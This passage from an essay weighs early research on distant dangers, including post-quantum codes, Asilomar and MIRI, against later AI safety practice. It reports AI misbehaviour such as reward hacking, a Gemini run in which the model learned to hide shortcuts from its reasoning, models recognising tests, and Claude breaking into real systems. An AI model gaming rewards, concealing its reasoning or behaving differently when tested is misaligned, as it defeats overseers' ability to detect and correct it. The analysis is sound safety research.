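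Many of the cases turned out to be reactions to existing problems. The chemist Clair Patterson, for example, campaigned against leaded petrol when the lead was already in the air. Other cases needed little research. Programmers could fix the year 2000 bug shortly before the date, and Switzerland's mountain fortifications were mainly a large building project. Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass famines that didn't come.

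AI Impacts judged six cases promising enough to study further, but discusses only five of them as promising. These are Alexander Fleming's warning about antibiotic resistance, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, codes that can resist a quantum computer, preparations for solar storms that could wreck power grids, and attempts to save the Cavendish banana from a fungus. Korzekwa put the Fukushima nuclear plant among the questionable cases, though it was rated as highly for further study as three of these five. None of the new cases scored higher than Leo Szilard's efforts against nuclear weapons, which Korzekwa included for comparison.

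Half an hour is very little time to research a historical case, as the top new case shows. Fleming said in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use of penicillin could breed resistant bacteria. Korzekwa placed this warning more than 20 years before the first documented resistance to penicillin. But resistance had already appeared when Fleming spoke. Doctors had found resistant staphylococci by the early 1940s, and Fleming mentioned in the same lecture that resistance had occasionally developed in patients.

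The survey's more useful finding is that the cases averaged only 3.8 on a feedback scale where 10 would mean almost none. People preparing New Orleans for a great hurricane could learn from smaller ones, and the Swiss could watch other countries' wars. AI Impacts offered two explanations. Feedback may be common even where people expect none, in which case AI safety researchers will probably get some too, or AI may be a rare exception. Since 2020 the first explanation has become more plausible for research on existing systems, because researchers can run experiments on them, but this feedback doesn't help against Bostrom's treacherous turn.

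### Codes against a machine that does not exist

The closest match to AI safety in the survey is post-quantum cryptography, the design of codes that would survive an attack by a quantum computer. When a browser connects to a bank, the two have to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. One common method works because a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant, but nobody knows a way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

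In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found that a quantum computer could quickly factor large numbers, which would break the RSA code. His method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating in that order. Because the pattern has length 4, the next step is to raise 7 to half of that, which gives 49. The numbers on either side are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. For a 600-digit number the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer could find its length quickly. A similar method breaks the other public-key codes in common use.

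Nobody had a quantum computer in 1994. In 2001 a team from IBM and Stanford used a very small one to factor 15. Russell Vought (2026) wrote in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a White House budget office memorandum, that no machine able to break real codes was yet known to exist.

Cryptographers needed codes based on problems that Shor's method doesn't help with. Robert McEliece had already published one in 1978, for other reasons. More appeared in the 1990s, based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The field grew slowly and held its first international workshop in Leuven in 2006. Ten years later the American standards agency, NIST, opened a public competition. It accepted 69 entries, and cryptographers spent the next several years trying to break them.

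One entry, SIKE, hid the secret key in a route from one elliptic curve to another. In early July 2022, NIST kept it under consideration as a possible later standard. By the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had broken it. SIKE made public where each secret route sent certain points, so that both parties could arrive at the same curve. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to work out the route from this extra information. Their attack broke the weakest version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. Specialists had studied the idea behind SIKE since it was introduced 11 years earlier.

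NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, and none of them uses SIKE's mathematics. Two are based on lattices and one on hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. Cryptographers can't be certain that these are safe either. Vought therefore allows agencies to use an old code and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both, and wants them to build systems whose codes are easy to replace.

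This case is strong evidence that people can sometimes solve a problem before the relevant technology exists. Cryptographers designed and tested defences against a machine nobody had built. They could do this because Shor had described exactly what the machine could do, and because many bad designs failed against ordinary computers. Hanson's people in the year 1000 had nothing comparable to work from. AI safety researchers have no such precise description of what a dangerous AI could do, so they can't check a proposed safeguard the way Castryck and Decru checked SIKE.

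### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, gave cryptographers a simple rule for deciding when to act. Let x be the number of years a secret has to last, y the number of years it will take to replace the old codes, and z the number of years until someone has the machine. There will be trouble if

x + y > z.

The first term is there because a spy can record a coded message today and keep it until a machine can read it.

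The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order from June 2026, requires the government's most important systems outside national security to use the new codes to exchange keys by the end of 2030 and to sign documents by the end of 2031. Vought gives the remaining systems until 2035 and thinks a code-breaking machine may arrive "in the coming decade".

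If the machine arrives in 2036 and a secret has to last ten years, then x is 10, y is 9 and z is 10. The sum of x and y is 19, so the government is nine years late. If a veterans' hospital that hasn't changed its codes sends a patient's file in 2034, the file should stay private until 2044, but anyone who recorded it can read it in 2036. For the most important systems, y is only four and a half years, so secrets that need to last up to five and a half years are safe. The government can wait a little longer to replace signatures, presumably because a forger needs the machine at the time of the forgery and gains nothing by recording old messages.

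Mosca's rule assumes that the new codes are ready to use. Vought says NIST's process took ten years, and those years have to be added to the rule's other two terms. The work then had to begin in 2007, 29 years before 2036. The Leuven workshop took place in 2006, so on these assumptions cryptographers started almost on time, and could have ignored Shor's result for its first 13 years without harm. But to protect a secret for 25 years, they would have needed to begin in 1992, two years before Shor found his method.

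Others have set similar deadlines. The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Timelines* reports that Britain wants its most important systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography by 2031 and the rest by 2035, and that Google has set a 2029 deadline for its own systems. The European Union plans to protect high-risk uses in critical infrastructure by the end of 2030, according to The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Security Deadlines are Here*.

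Even these dates may be too late, because AI may threaten current cryptography regardless of progress in quantum computing. Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reported on 3 December that AI developers had privately told the American National Security Agency about discoveries affecting current cryptography. American, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies then urged everyone to switch to post-quantum cryptography sooner. People who prepared for quantum computers may therefore be partly ready for AI, but they may have less protection than they hoped, since AI could find weaknesses in the new codes as well.

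The counterpart of Mosca's rule for AI doesn't need x, because an AI built in 2040 can't make a system misbehave if people switched that system off in 2030. Work that starts today will be late if the lead time, r + y, is greater than z, where r is the number of years researchers need to find a way to make human-level AI safe, y is the number of years developers need to adopt it, and z is the number of years until human-level AI arrives. If r is 15 and y is 3, researchers who start now will be ready in 2044. They will probably be too late on Ord's forecast, which has a median of 2038, but will have at least 80 years to spare on Hanson's.

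The left-hand side is much harder to estimate in the AI safety version. Cryptographers had a candidate code from the start and had replaced old codes before, so they could estimate r and y reasonably well. Nobody knows whether 15 years is a sensible value of r for AI safety, or whether researchers will find a solution at all. Better forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive would not remove this uncertainty.

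### Szilard and the secrecy of fission

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms can split. He persuaded the British Admiralty to keep his 1934 patent secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a case study by Katja Grace, concludes that he may have wanted to hide the technology or to interest the military in it, and that the patent achieved neither aim.

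In 1935 Leo Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to one another. The historian Spencer Weart found in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists received him coolly. They disliked secrecy and thought the nuclear chain reaction he envisaged was unworkable. They were right about the mechanisms he was considering at the time.

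Szilard learned of fission in New York in January 1939. On 2 February he wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot about keeping results secret. By early April he and a few friends had won over two leading British physicists, a rival group in Washington and Niels Bohr. Enrico Fermi had reluctantly agreed to delay a paper. Their plan was much like the one from 1935, except that journals would now accept papers, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but delay printing them.

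Joliot's team in Paris refused to keep its results secret. They didn't believe everyone would keep to the agreement, which seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the profession. They also expected nuclear power stations long before bombs. An inaccurate press report had led them to think the secret was already out. On 22 April they published an estimate of how many neutrons fission releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

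Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor, and Louis Turner withheld a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. But Toby Ord points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that Soviet physicists published a correct result on graphite in a leading American journal the same year, which the Germans seem not to have noticed. MIRI concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project but this may have made little difference, since the project was far behind for other reasons.

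Szilard was in effect a core group of one. Before fission was discovered, his work did nothing to stop the bomb, but it gave him a plan that he could act on within weeks of the news. He failed in 1939 mostly because he lacked standing. Weart suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. This supports Hanson's worry that outsiders won't believe the people who keep watch, and suggests that a core group should include some people the rest of the profession already trusts.

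### The Asilomar meeting

Biologists in the 1970s dealt with a new danger without any early work. In 1973 they learned of a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms. Some feared that a laboratory might accidentally create a dangerous germ, such as a common gut bacterium that caused cancer. In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg asked for a pause in certain experiments, and everyone complied. The following February scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules, which the main American funder of medical research adopted.

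Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found no evidence that anyone had foreseen the technology many years ahead. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told her that the participants had spent little time on dangers more than five years away. The whole response took less than two years. Hanson expects people to handle most dangers this way.

But the danger turned out to be close to non-existent, so the rules never faced a real test. One precaution was to use a strain of bacteria that scientists believed couldn't survive outside the laboratory, but it was hardier than they thought. Grace also points out that the value of such rules depends on how bad an accident would be. Suppose a germ escapes once a month and better procedures halve the chance. They would halve the harm if the germ causes stomach aches, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if the first escape would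 destroy civilisation.

The biologists could also draw on earlier experience. Doctors had long used quarantine and protective clothing, and many of the scientists knew from an earlier conference about the risks of handling tumour viruses. Developers who see the first signs of danger in a human-level AI may have no such practices to borrow unless someone has worked them out beforehand.

Several participants remarked that biologists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Robert Pollack, who first warned Berg, said he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had affected his own work. This is a reason to want some of the people studying a danger to have no experiments of their own at stake.

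### Rules for replicators that nobody has built

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He warned that such machines might escape and consume the living world, an outcome that became known as "grey goo". Members of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, discussed possible safeguards throughout the 1990s, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a history and technical survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle.

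Specialists outlined rules for developing nanotechnology at a workshop in Monterey in February 1999, according to Neil Jacobstein's *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*. One rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Jacobstein was still revising the rules seven years later and had reached the sixth draft in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006).

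Nobody has built such a machine in the 27 years since the workshop, and no laboratory needed the rules to proceed. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories wouldn't need any part that could replicate on its own, so even if the technology arrived, its developers would have little reason to create the danger the rules were meant to prevent.

The products that companies did sell as nanotechnology raised a different concern, that people might inhale tiny particles and fibres. In 2008 researchers found that long carbon nanotubes could cause inflammation in mice much as asbestos does. Toxicologists studied this with fairly ordinary methods and existing materials. The case is a good example of what Ord calls nearsightedness, since people who tried to make nanotechnology safe decades ahead put much of their effort into the wrong danger.

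However, the waste was small, because a few workshops and a document cost very little. The rules will also be available if anyone ever builds a replicator. A funder could reasonably have paid for this work even if it was unlikely to be needed. Employing a thousand people to work on grey goo in 1999 would have been a much worse mistake.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | How far ahead people worked | Who did the early work | How concrete the danger was | What later discoveries and tools did |
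|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum codes | 30 years from Shor's method to the first standards, and the machine still doesn't exist | A small field, with hundreds of people by 2017 | Very: Shor had described the attack exactly | New mathematics exposed weak designs, but nobody needed a quantum computer |
| Szilard | 11 years from the patent to the bomb | One man until 1939, then a handful | Vague until the discovery of fission | Fission made the danger clear enough to persuade others |
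| Asilomar | Hardly at all | Nobody beforehand, then about 140 people at the meeting | Specific experiments, but the risk was unknown | Later research showed that the risk was tiny |
| Replicators | At least 27 years from the first workshop | Small workshops | A detailed idea with no working example | Real products raised a different problem |

Cryptographers achieved the most and worked further ahead than Szilard did. They had an exact description of the danger, which Szilard lacked until 1939 and the nanotechnologists never had. The amount of warning doesn't explain which efforts did well. Four cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that whether people can already describe a danger precisely enough to test a defence matters more than how many years away it is.

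AI safety research includes both kinds of work. People who study how existing language models deceive their users have a concrete problem and can run experiments on it. People who work on the mathematics of future AI use methods like those of the early cryptographers, but they must decide for themselves what the danger is before they can prove anything about it.

None of these efforts had a large staff in its early years. A small research community came up with most of the early ideas for post-quantum codes, and more people began working on them once NIST set a common goal and a deadline. This fits Hanson's proposal for a core group fairly well. The group would have to survive until somebody set such a goal. Cryptographers could do that easily because universities paid them to work on interesting mathematics whether or not a quantum computer was ever built.

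The two cases in which scientists tried to restrain their own research may be harder to repeat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) covers six cases that somewhat resemble AI development, including Szilard and Asilomar. It concludes that scientists and firms are more likely to restrain themselves when the danger is obvious, the field is small and the government looks ready to step in. AI development is no longer a small field, and its leading companies compete for hundreds of billions of dollars.

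### Missing cases

AI Impacts found its cases by asking people what they remembered and searching written records, a method that favours efforts that had results. Suppose people made 100 early efforts against distant dangers and 10 worked. If historians recorded every success but only one failure in ten, a survey would find 10 successes and 9 failures, giving a success rate of 53 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent.

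Other errors make early work look less useful than it was. When prevention works, people may decide that there was never any danger, as many did after the year 2000 bug caused little trouble. People may also notice a large response but miss the small early efforts that made it possible. Grace gives the example of a protest that could happen only because, much earlier, one person had convinced some friends that a problem was worth looking into. She looked for a similar early effort behind Asilomar and didn't find one, but she could easily have missed it.

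It is also hard to say what counts as early work on a danger. In the late 1970s, Merkle, who later helped to write the book on self-replicating machines, invented a way of signing documents with hash functions. One of NIST's three 2024 standards for resisting quantum computers is built on his idea, although he wasn't trying to defend against quantum computers, which hardly anyone had thought of at the time. His work on replicators was aimed at a particular future technology but has had no such use so far. A survey of people who set out to prevent a distant danger would include his work on replicators but not his signature method.

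A fairer test would start with a list of warnings made at the time and follow all of them, including those that came to nothing. None of these studies did that. The NIST competition comes closest, because the agency published every entry it accepted, whether or not it later failed. In 2023, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein counted nearly half of the 69 entries as less secure than they were supposed to be. Specialists had designed them for a precisely stated problem, and their rivals had strong reasons to look for mistakes. Early ideas about AI safety had vaguer aims and fewer people looking for flaws, so it would be surprising if a larger share of them had held up.

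## What the small early AI safety groups produced

From 2000 to about 2020, a few small groups worked on AI safety while most experts thought human-level AI was decades away. This is roughly what Hanson recommends, and enough time has passed to check which of their results anyone used. MIRI put most of its research effort into a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason. Researchers at OpenAI, Google and a few universities started later and looked for safety problems in the learning systems they already had.

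### A theory of ideal agents

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* sets out three challenges for the institute: designing an AI agent that reliably pursues whatever objectives its makers give it, making agents that tolerate their makers' mistakes, and working out which objectives to give them. The institute began mainly with the first because it offered the most questions that researchers could already work on.

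Daniel Dewey, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, talked at length with MIRI about why this research mattered. The best case he could reconstruct was that people won't be able to correct an advanced AI once it is capable enough, and that if its designers have no satisfying account of how it ought to reason, they will make many mistakes, even a small one of which could be catastrophic. MIRI accepted this as a decent summary, with some rewording.

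*Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in September 2016, is probably the institute's best-known result. It deals with uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A very distant digit of pi either is 7 or isn't, so an ideal reasoner would give "this digit is 7" a probability of 0 or 1. A real machine that can't finish the calculation should presumably give it 10 per cent. Nobody had a general rule that gave this answer and also worked for harder statements, such as ones about the machine's own beliefs.

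Garrabrant and his colleagues imagined a market in which traders buy and sell shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price serves as a probability. The prices are reasonable if no trader with a fast enough strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit is 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader who sells a share in each statement collects 30 cents each time and pays out $1 about one time in ten. She gains 20 cents a share on average, and her profits grow without limit. Prices that obey the rule must therefore settle at about 10 cents. For the same reason, prices must come to reflect any pattern that a fast strategy could exploit, often long before anyone could prove the statements one by one.

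The paper also proves that a computer program can find such prices. The program goes through all possible trading strategies, gives each a limited budget, and sets prices at which the strategies together can't profit. It would take far too long to run on any practical problem. Logical induction is an elegant answer to a question about reasoning, but no AI company is known to have built anything on it.

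### Two outside reviews

In 2016 Open Philanthropy set up an unusually thorough review to decide how much money to give MIRI. MIRI submitted five of its best results from the previous 18 months, four of them about uncertainty in mathematics. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four of the funder's technical advisers reviewed the papers. Logical induction was still unpublished, so MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, and no outside academic saw it.

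Most of the reviewers thought MIRI's work was technically non-trivial but unimpressive, though one paper on computer-checked proofs impressed its outside reviewer. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the work as a whole to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. This looks like a poor return on the $1.65 million MIRI spent in 2015, although Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection of work that favoured newer staff.

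MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If so, the review is weak evidence about the quality of the mathematics. Even so, engineers in a hurry are unlikely to use results that experts need months to appreciate.

The advisers were more critical of the work's relevance. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading AI systems are all built with deep learning.

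Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave the smaller sum partly because its judgment might be wrong. Few people were qualified to judge the research, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic. These are reasonable grounds for funding a core group, since a small grant keeps an unusual approach going without committing the whole field to it.

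In 2017 Dewey published his own estimate that MIRI's theory had around a 10 per cent chance of proving very helpful, allowing for other safety research that might make it unnecessary. He had found no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone design or repair a working AI system. He also noted that few AI researchers supported the theory, but he didn't treat this as conclusive, because few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he believed was a very significant advance in philosophy.

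Later that year Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy's advisers still mostly doubted MIRI's approach.

### MIRI changes course

MIRI had already begun to hedge in May 2016, when it announced that half of its team would study how to specify goals and guard against errors in advanced systems inspired by neural networks. It put that programme aside in 2017, after some of its leaders had left, and started other research that it mostly kept private. In December 2020 it announced that this research had largely failed, because neither Eliezer Yudkowsky nor Nate Soares had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. Garrabrant and others continued with the mathematical theory.

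In January 2024, MIRI's first priority became persuading governments and the public to halt the development of more powerful AI, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, whoever did it. Some of its leaders also hope that more intelligent people could one day solve alignment.

MIRI started about 20 years before chatbots became popular and, by its own account, did not solve the problem. This is weaker evidence against early work than it sounds, because MIRI spent only part of that time on research. According to Open Philanthropy, it moved to full-time technical research only in 2013, after years of mainly writing about the problem and organising conferences. Perhaps a dozen people worked on the mathematics for seven years. Their record shows that a small group can fail over that time, but it is little evidence of what a larger or longer effort would have achieved.

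MIRI had more success in getting other people to work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy credits it with writing in depth about how to give an AI the right values as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention. Conversations with MIRI's staff also contributed to Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI risk a focus area, and Open Philanthropy later spent far more on the field than MIRI ever did. Ord's guess that field building was worth more than direct work at this stage fits MIRI's record well. But Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made many mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem.

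Some early theory dealt with learning methods that engineers already used. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* describes work on agents that people can safely interrupt, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the institute. Suppose a robot can work indoors or outdoors, and its owner switches it off and carries it inside whenever it rains. The interruptions reduce its reward for outdoor work, so it may learn to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong showed that one common method, Q-learning, avoids this because it rates an action by the best thing the robot could do next, even if somebody stops the robot from doing it. The language models behind today's chatbots learn in other ways, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

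### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They chose five problems that they thought machine-learning researchers could study with existing systems, and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because going round it takes longer |
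| Reward hacking | Switch off its cameras because it earns points for seeing no mess |
| Limited supervision | Throw away a phone because its owner can't check every object |
| Unsafe exploration | Try a new way of mopping and put a wet mop in a socket |
| Change of setting | Use habits from an office that are dangerous in a factory |

Few of these worries were new, but the paper turned them into experiments that an ordinary graduate student could run. MIRI called it a "very promising" agenda in its newsletter, although it competed with MIRI's own.

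Four of the six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Christiano, were also the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy that year. They were capable judges, but they favored their own approach, which is a reason to give their verdict on MIRI a little less weight. Since then, AI companies have used research in the advisers' style far more than MIRI's research.

Within months, in December 2016, OpenAI described an example of reward hacking by an AI that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, with no direct reward for finishing. The AI found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average without completing the race.

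### Learning from human preferences

One response to reward hacking is to have people teach an AI by comparing examples of its behaviour, instead of writing the scoring rule by hand. Christiano, Amodei and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

The AI first acts more or less at random. A person watches two video clips of it, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give clips scores that match these choices. If the total scores of two clips are a and b, the reward model predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

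e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b).

If two clips score 2 and 1, for example, the program predicts a 73 per cent chance that the person will choose the first. If the person picks the second, the program adjusts the scores. Meanwhile, the AI practises to raise its score, which produces new clips for the person to compare.

The researchers tried this on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the real scores from the AI. With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots learned nearly as well as ones that could see the real score. The games took about 5,500 comparisons and gave mixed results. In a driving game, the AI did better than one trained on the real score, because people rewarded it for getting closer to other cars before it had learned to overtake them. In another game, it never learned to pass the first level. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the AI did.

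The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a skill for which they had no ready-made score. The training required about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

Their experiments also showed how the method could go wrong, in a small example of the outer alignment problem. A robot hand meant to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to hold the ball. This fooled the people comparing clips, and the reward model learned to reward the behavior.

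OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019 and to summaries of news and online posts in 2020. For InstructGPT, in 2022, it hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's answers. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). OpenAI trained ChatGPT with nearly the same procedure later that year, and other AI companies adopted versions of it.

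Learning from preferences may have contributed less to these systems' good behaviour than to their usefulness. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* traced most of the safety-relevant traits of the company's Gemini models to two other stages of training, one in which the model learns from a vast amount of text and one in which it imitates example answers. The researchers had not expected this, and warned that it might not hold for other companies' models. Dewey's preferred alternative to MIRI's theory in 2017 was to train AI to reason from human examples as well as human approval, so he was right about the direction whichever of the two contributed more.

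This is the clearest case of early safety research that people went on to use. The researchers worked with toy robots and video games, and within about five years their method was part of a very different kind of system. That counts against Hanson's view that useful work has to wait for a concrete design. But the researchers needed neural networks that could already learn games and movement, which barely existed before 2013. A group trying the same experiment in 2000 would probably have failed.

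### Three predictions from 2015

The three problems Scott Alexander described in 2015 on his blog, Slate Star Codex, are another test. He said he would be extraordinarily surprised if future systems neither learned from reward nor made decisions by formal mathematics.

Companies do train today's systems with rewards, and his first problem, that a machine might go after the reward instead of the task, has appeared in a milder form. AI systems often find shortcuts to a high score, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't do the job. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which these shortcuts became harder to see. Google explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally covered the model's written reasoning, the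 notes it makes before it answers.

In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes figures showing that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent over the run, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the scorer couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

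Alexander was wrong about when the problem would appear. He thought that AI with the abilities of a dog would not learn to tamper with its reward, and that even human-level AI might not. But the problem appeared in the boat in the lagoon, which was much less capable than a dog. This helps researchers, who can study the failure in weak systems. He also feared that an AI would give up everything else to raise its own score, but none has.

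The latest OpenAI and Anthropic models may also be far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Google's experiment is a reason to ask how the testers detected cheating, since a model that has learned not to mention its cheating will look more honest than it is.

His second problem was a machine that gives in to any stranger who promises a large enough reward. This has hardly appeared, because chatbots don't normally decide by multiplying probabilities by payoffs. They learn from human writing, and seem to have picked up some of people's scepticism about absurd offers. Strangers do talk chatbots into breaking their rules, but they use role-play, false claims and hidden instructions, which have little to do with decision theory. The problem could still matter if engineers build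 systems that plan by explicit calculation.

Alexander's third problem was literal obedience. He thought a robot forbidden to let anyone come to harm might ban cigarettes or lock everybody up for their own safety. Current chatbots understand that nobody wants this. Critics of MIRI say its researchers expected common sense to be much harder to teach. MIRI's defenders answer that the worry was always whether an AI would care what people want, not whether it would know. Alexander drew the same distinction in 2015, when he wrote that an AI might be smart enough to understand what people mean but would still need the desire to act on it.

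Four recent incidents partly resemble literal obedience. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers security tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. The incidents don't fully match Alexander's genie, because Claude was doing what its instructions described and the false statement came from people. But they show that an AI can do real damage by carrying out a task based on false premises. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four incidents. A wider search of 481 million found no others as serious.

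One of the three predictions has largely come true, one has partly come true in a changed form, and one has not yet mattered. Alexander chose his examples well for someone writing seven years before ChatGPT, but a researcher who divided her time equally among them would have spent a third of it on a problem that today's systems don't have.

### Whether safety research speeds up AI

Learning from preferences made chatbots pleasant to use, and their success drew enormous investment into AI. Critics argue that safety researchers therefore helped bring the danger closer. The objection also applies to researchers' careers. Amodei and Olah, who both worked on *Concrete Problems*, later helped found Anthropic, which builds some of the most powerful models in the world.

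Some researchers choose their topics with the risk of speeding up AI development in mind. A commenter on *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, a discussion of MIRI's theory of agents, wanted researchers to prefer questions that were less likely to bring human-level AI forward. From 2018 MIRI kept much of its new research private by default, partly because it feared helping AI developers. But secrecy prevents other people from checking or using the results. Research that nobody can apply may carry the least risk of speeding up AI, but Open Philanthropy and its advisers suspected in 2016 that safety work would do most good when it was closely tied to the most advanced AI development.

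Christiano answered the objection in January 2023 by arguing that learning from preferences was a fairly simple idea that others would soon have adopted, and that imitating good examples worked nearly as well at the time. Safety researchers were a small share of the people in AI and weren't trying to speed it up, so they probably accounted for little of the progress. He also thought that holding the technique back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that change would have been faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake.

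His argument about what others would have done is plausible but hard to test. InstructGPT's advantage over a far larger model suggests that the training had commercial value, so its effect on investment was probably not negligible. How much this matters depends on when a person expects human-level AI. A technique that brings it one year closer uses up a fifth of the time left to prepare if it is five years away, but only a hundredth if it is a century away. The objection is therefore weakest for the people this debate began with, who expect a long wait.

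Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it starts a "race to the top". In an October reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he says a company has much more influence on its rivals' standards if it is at the frontier. Calvin had pointed to Anthropic's heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and to its decision to drop a promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei called the spending ordinary business and said the company needed more flexibility. A small research group that publishes a technique has much less effect on the pace of AI than a company with these resources, so Calvin's objection applies more strongly to Anthropic than to the kind of core group Hanson has in mind.

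Safety research could also make later failures worse by removing the small ones that would have warned people. In Google's training run, for example, the penalty hid the shortcuts without stopping them. Dragan and Popa cite the run to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Safety researchers found this problem, and engineers who had never looked for it would have been more likely to make the same mistake in a real product. Researchers can reduce the danger of hiding failures by keeping some evidence out of training and using it only to check the result.

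### How far the problem is from solved

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* relies heavily on ideas that the early groups developed. Much of it concerns the possibility that a model has harmful goals and hides them. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for the models it had in July, up from very low in its previous report, in February.

Anthropic's argument rests partly on the claim that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". As evidence, it cites its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, its review of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It says that each of these, taken alone, makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

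Several weak checks can add up to a strong one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose four checks would each miss a hidden problem one time in four. If they are independent, all four will miss it only one time in 256. But a model that can tell when people are testing it may behave well for that reason, which is the practical form of Bostrom's treacherous turn. Several checks could then fail together, and the true figure could be much closer to one in four. Anthropic lists this risk among the limitations of its report, since models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

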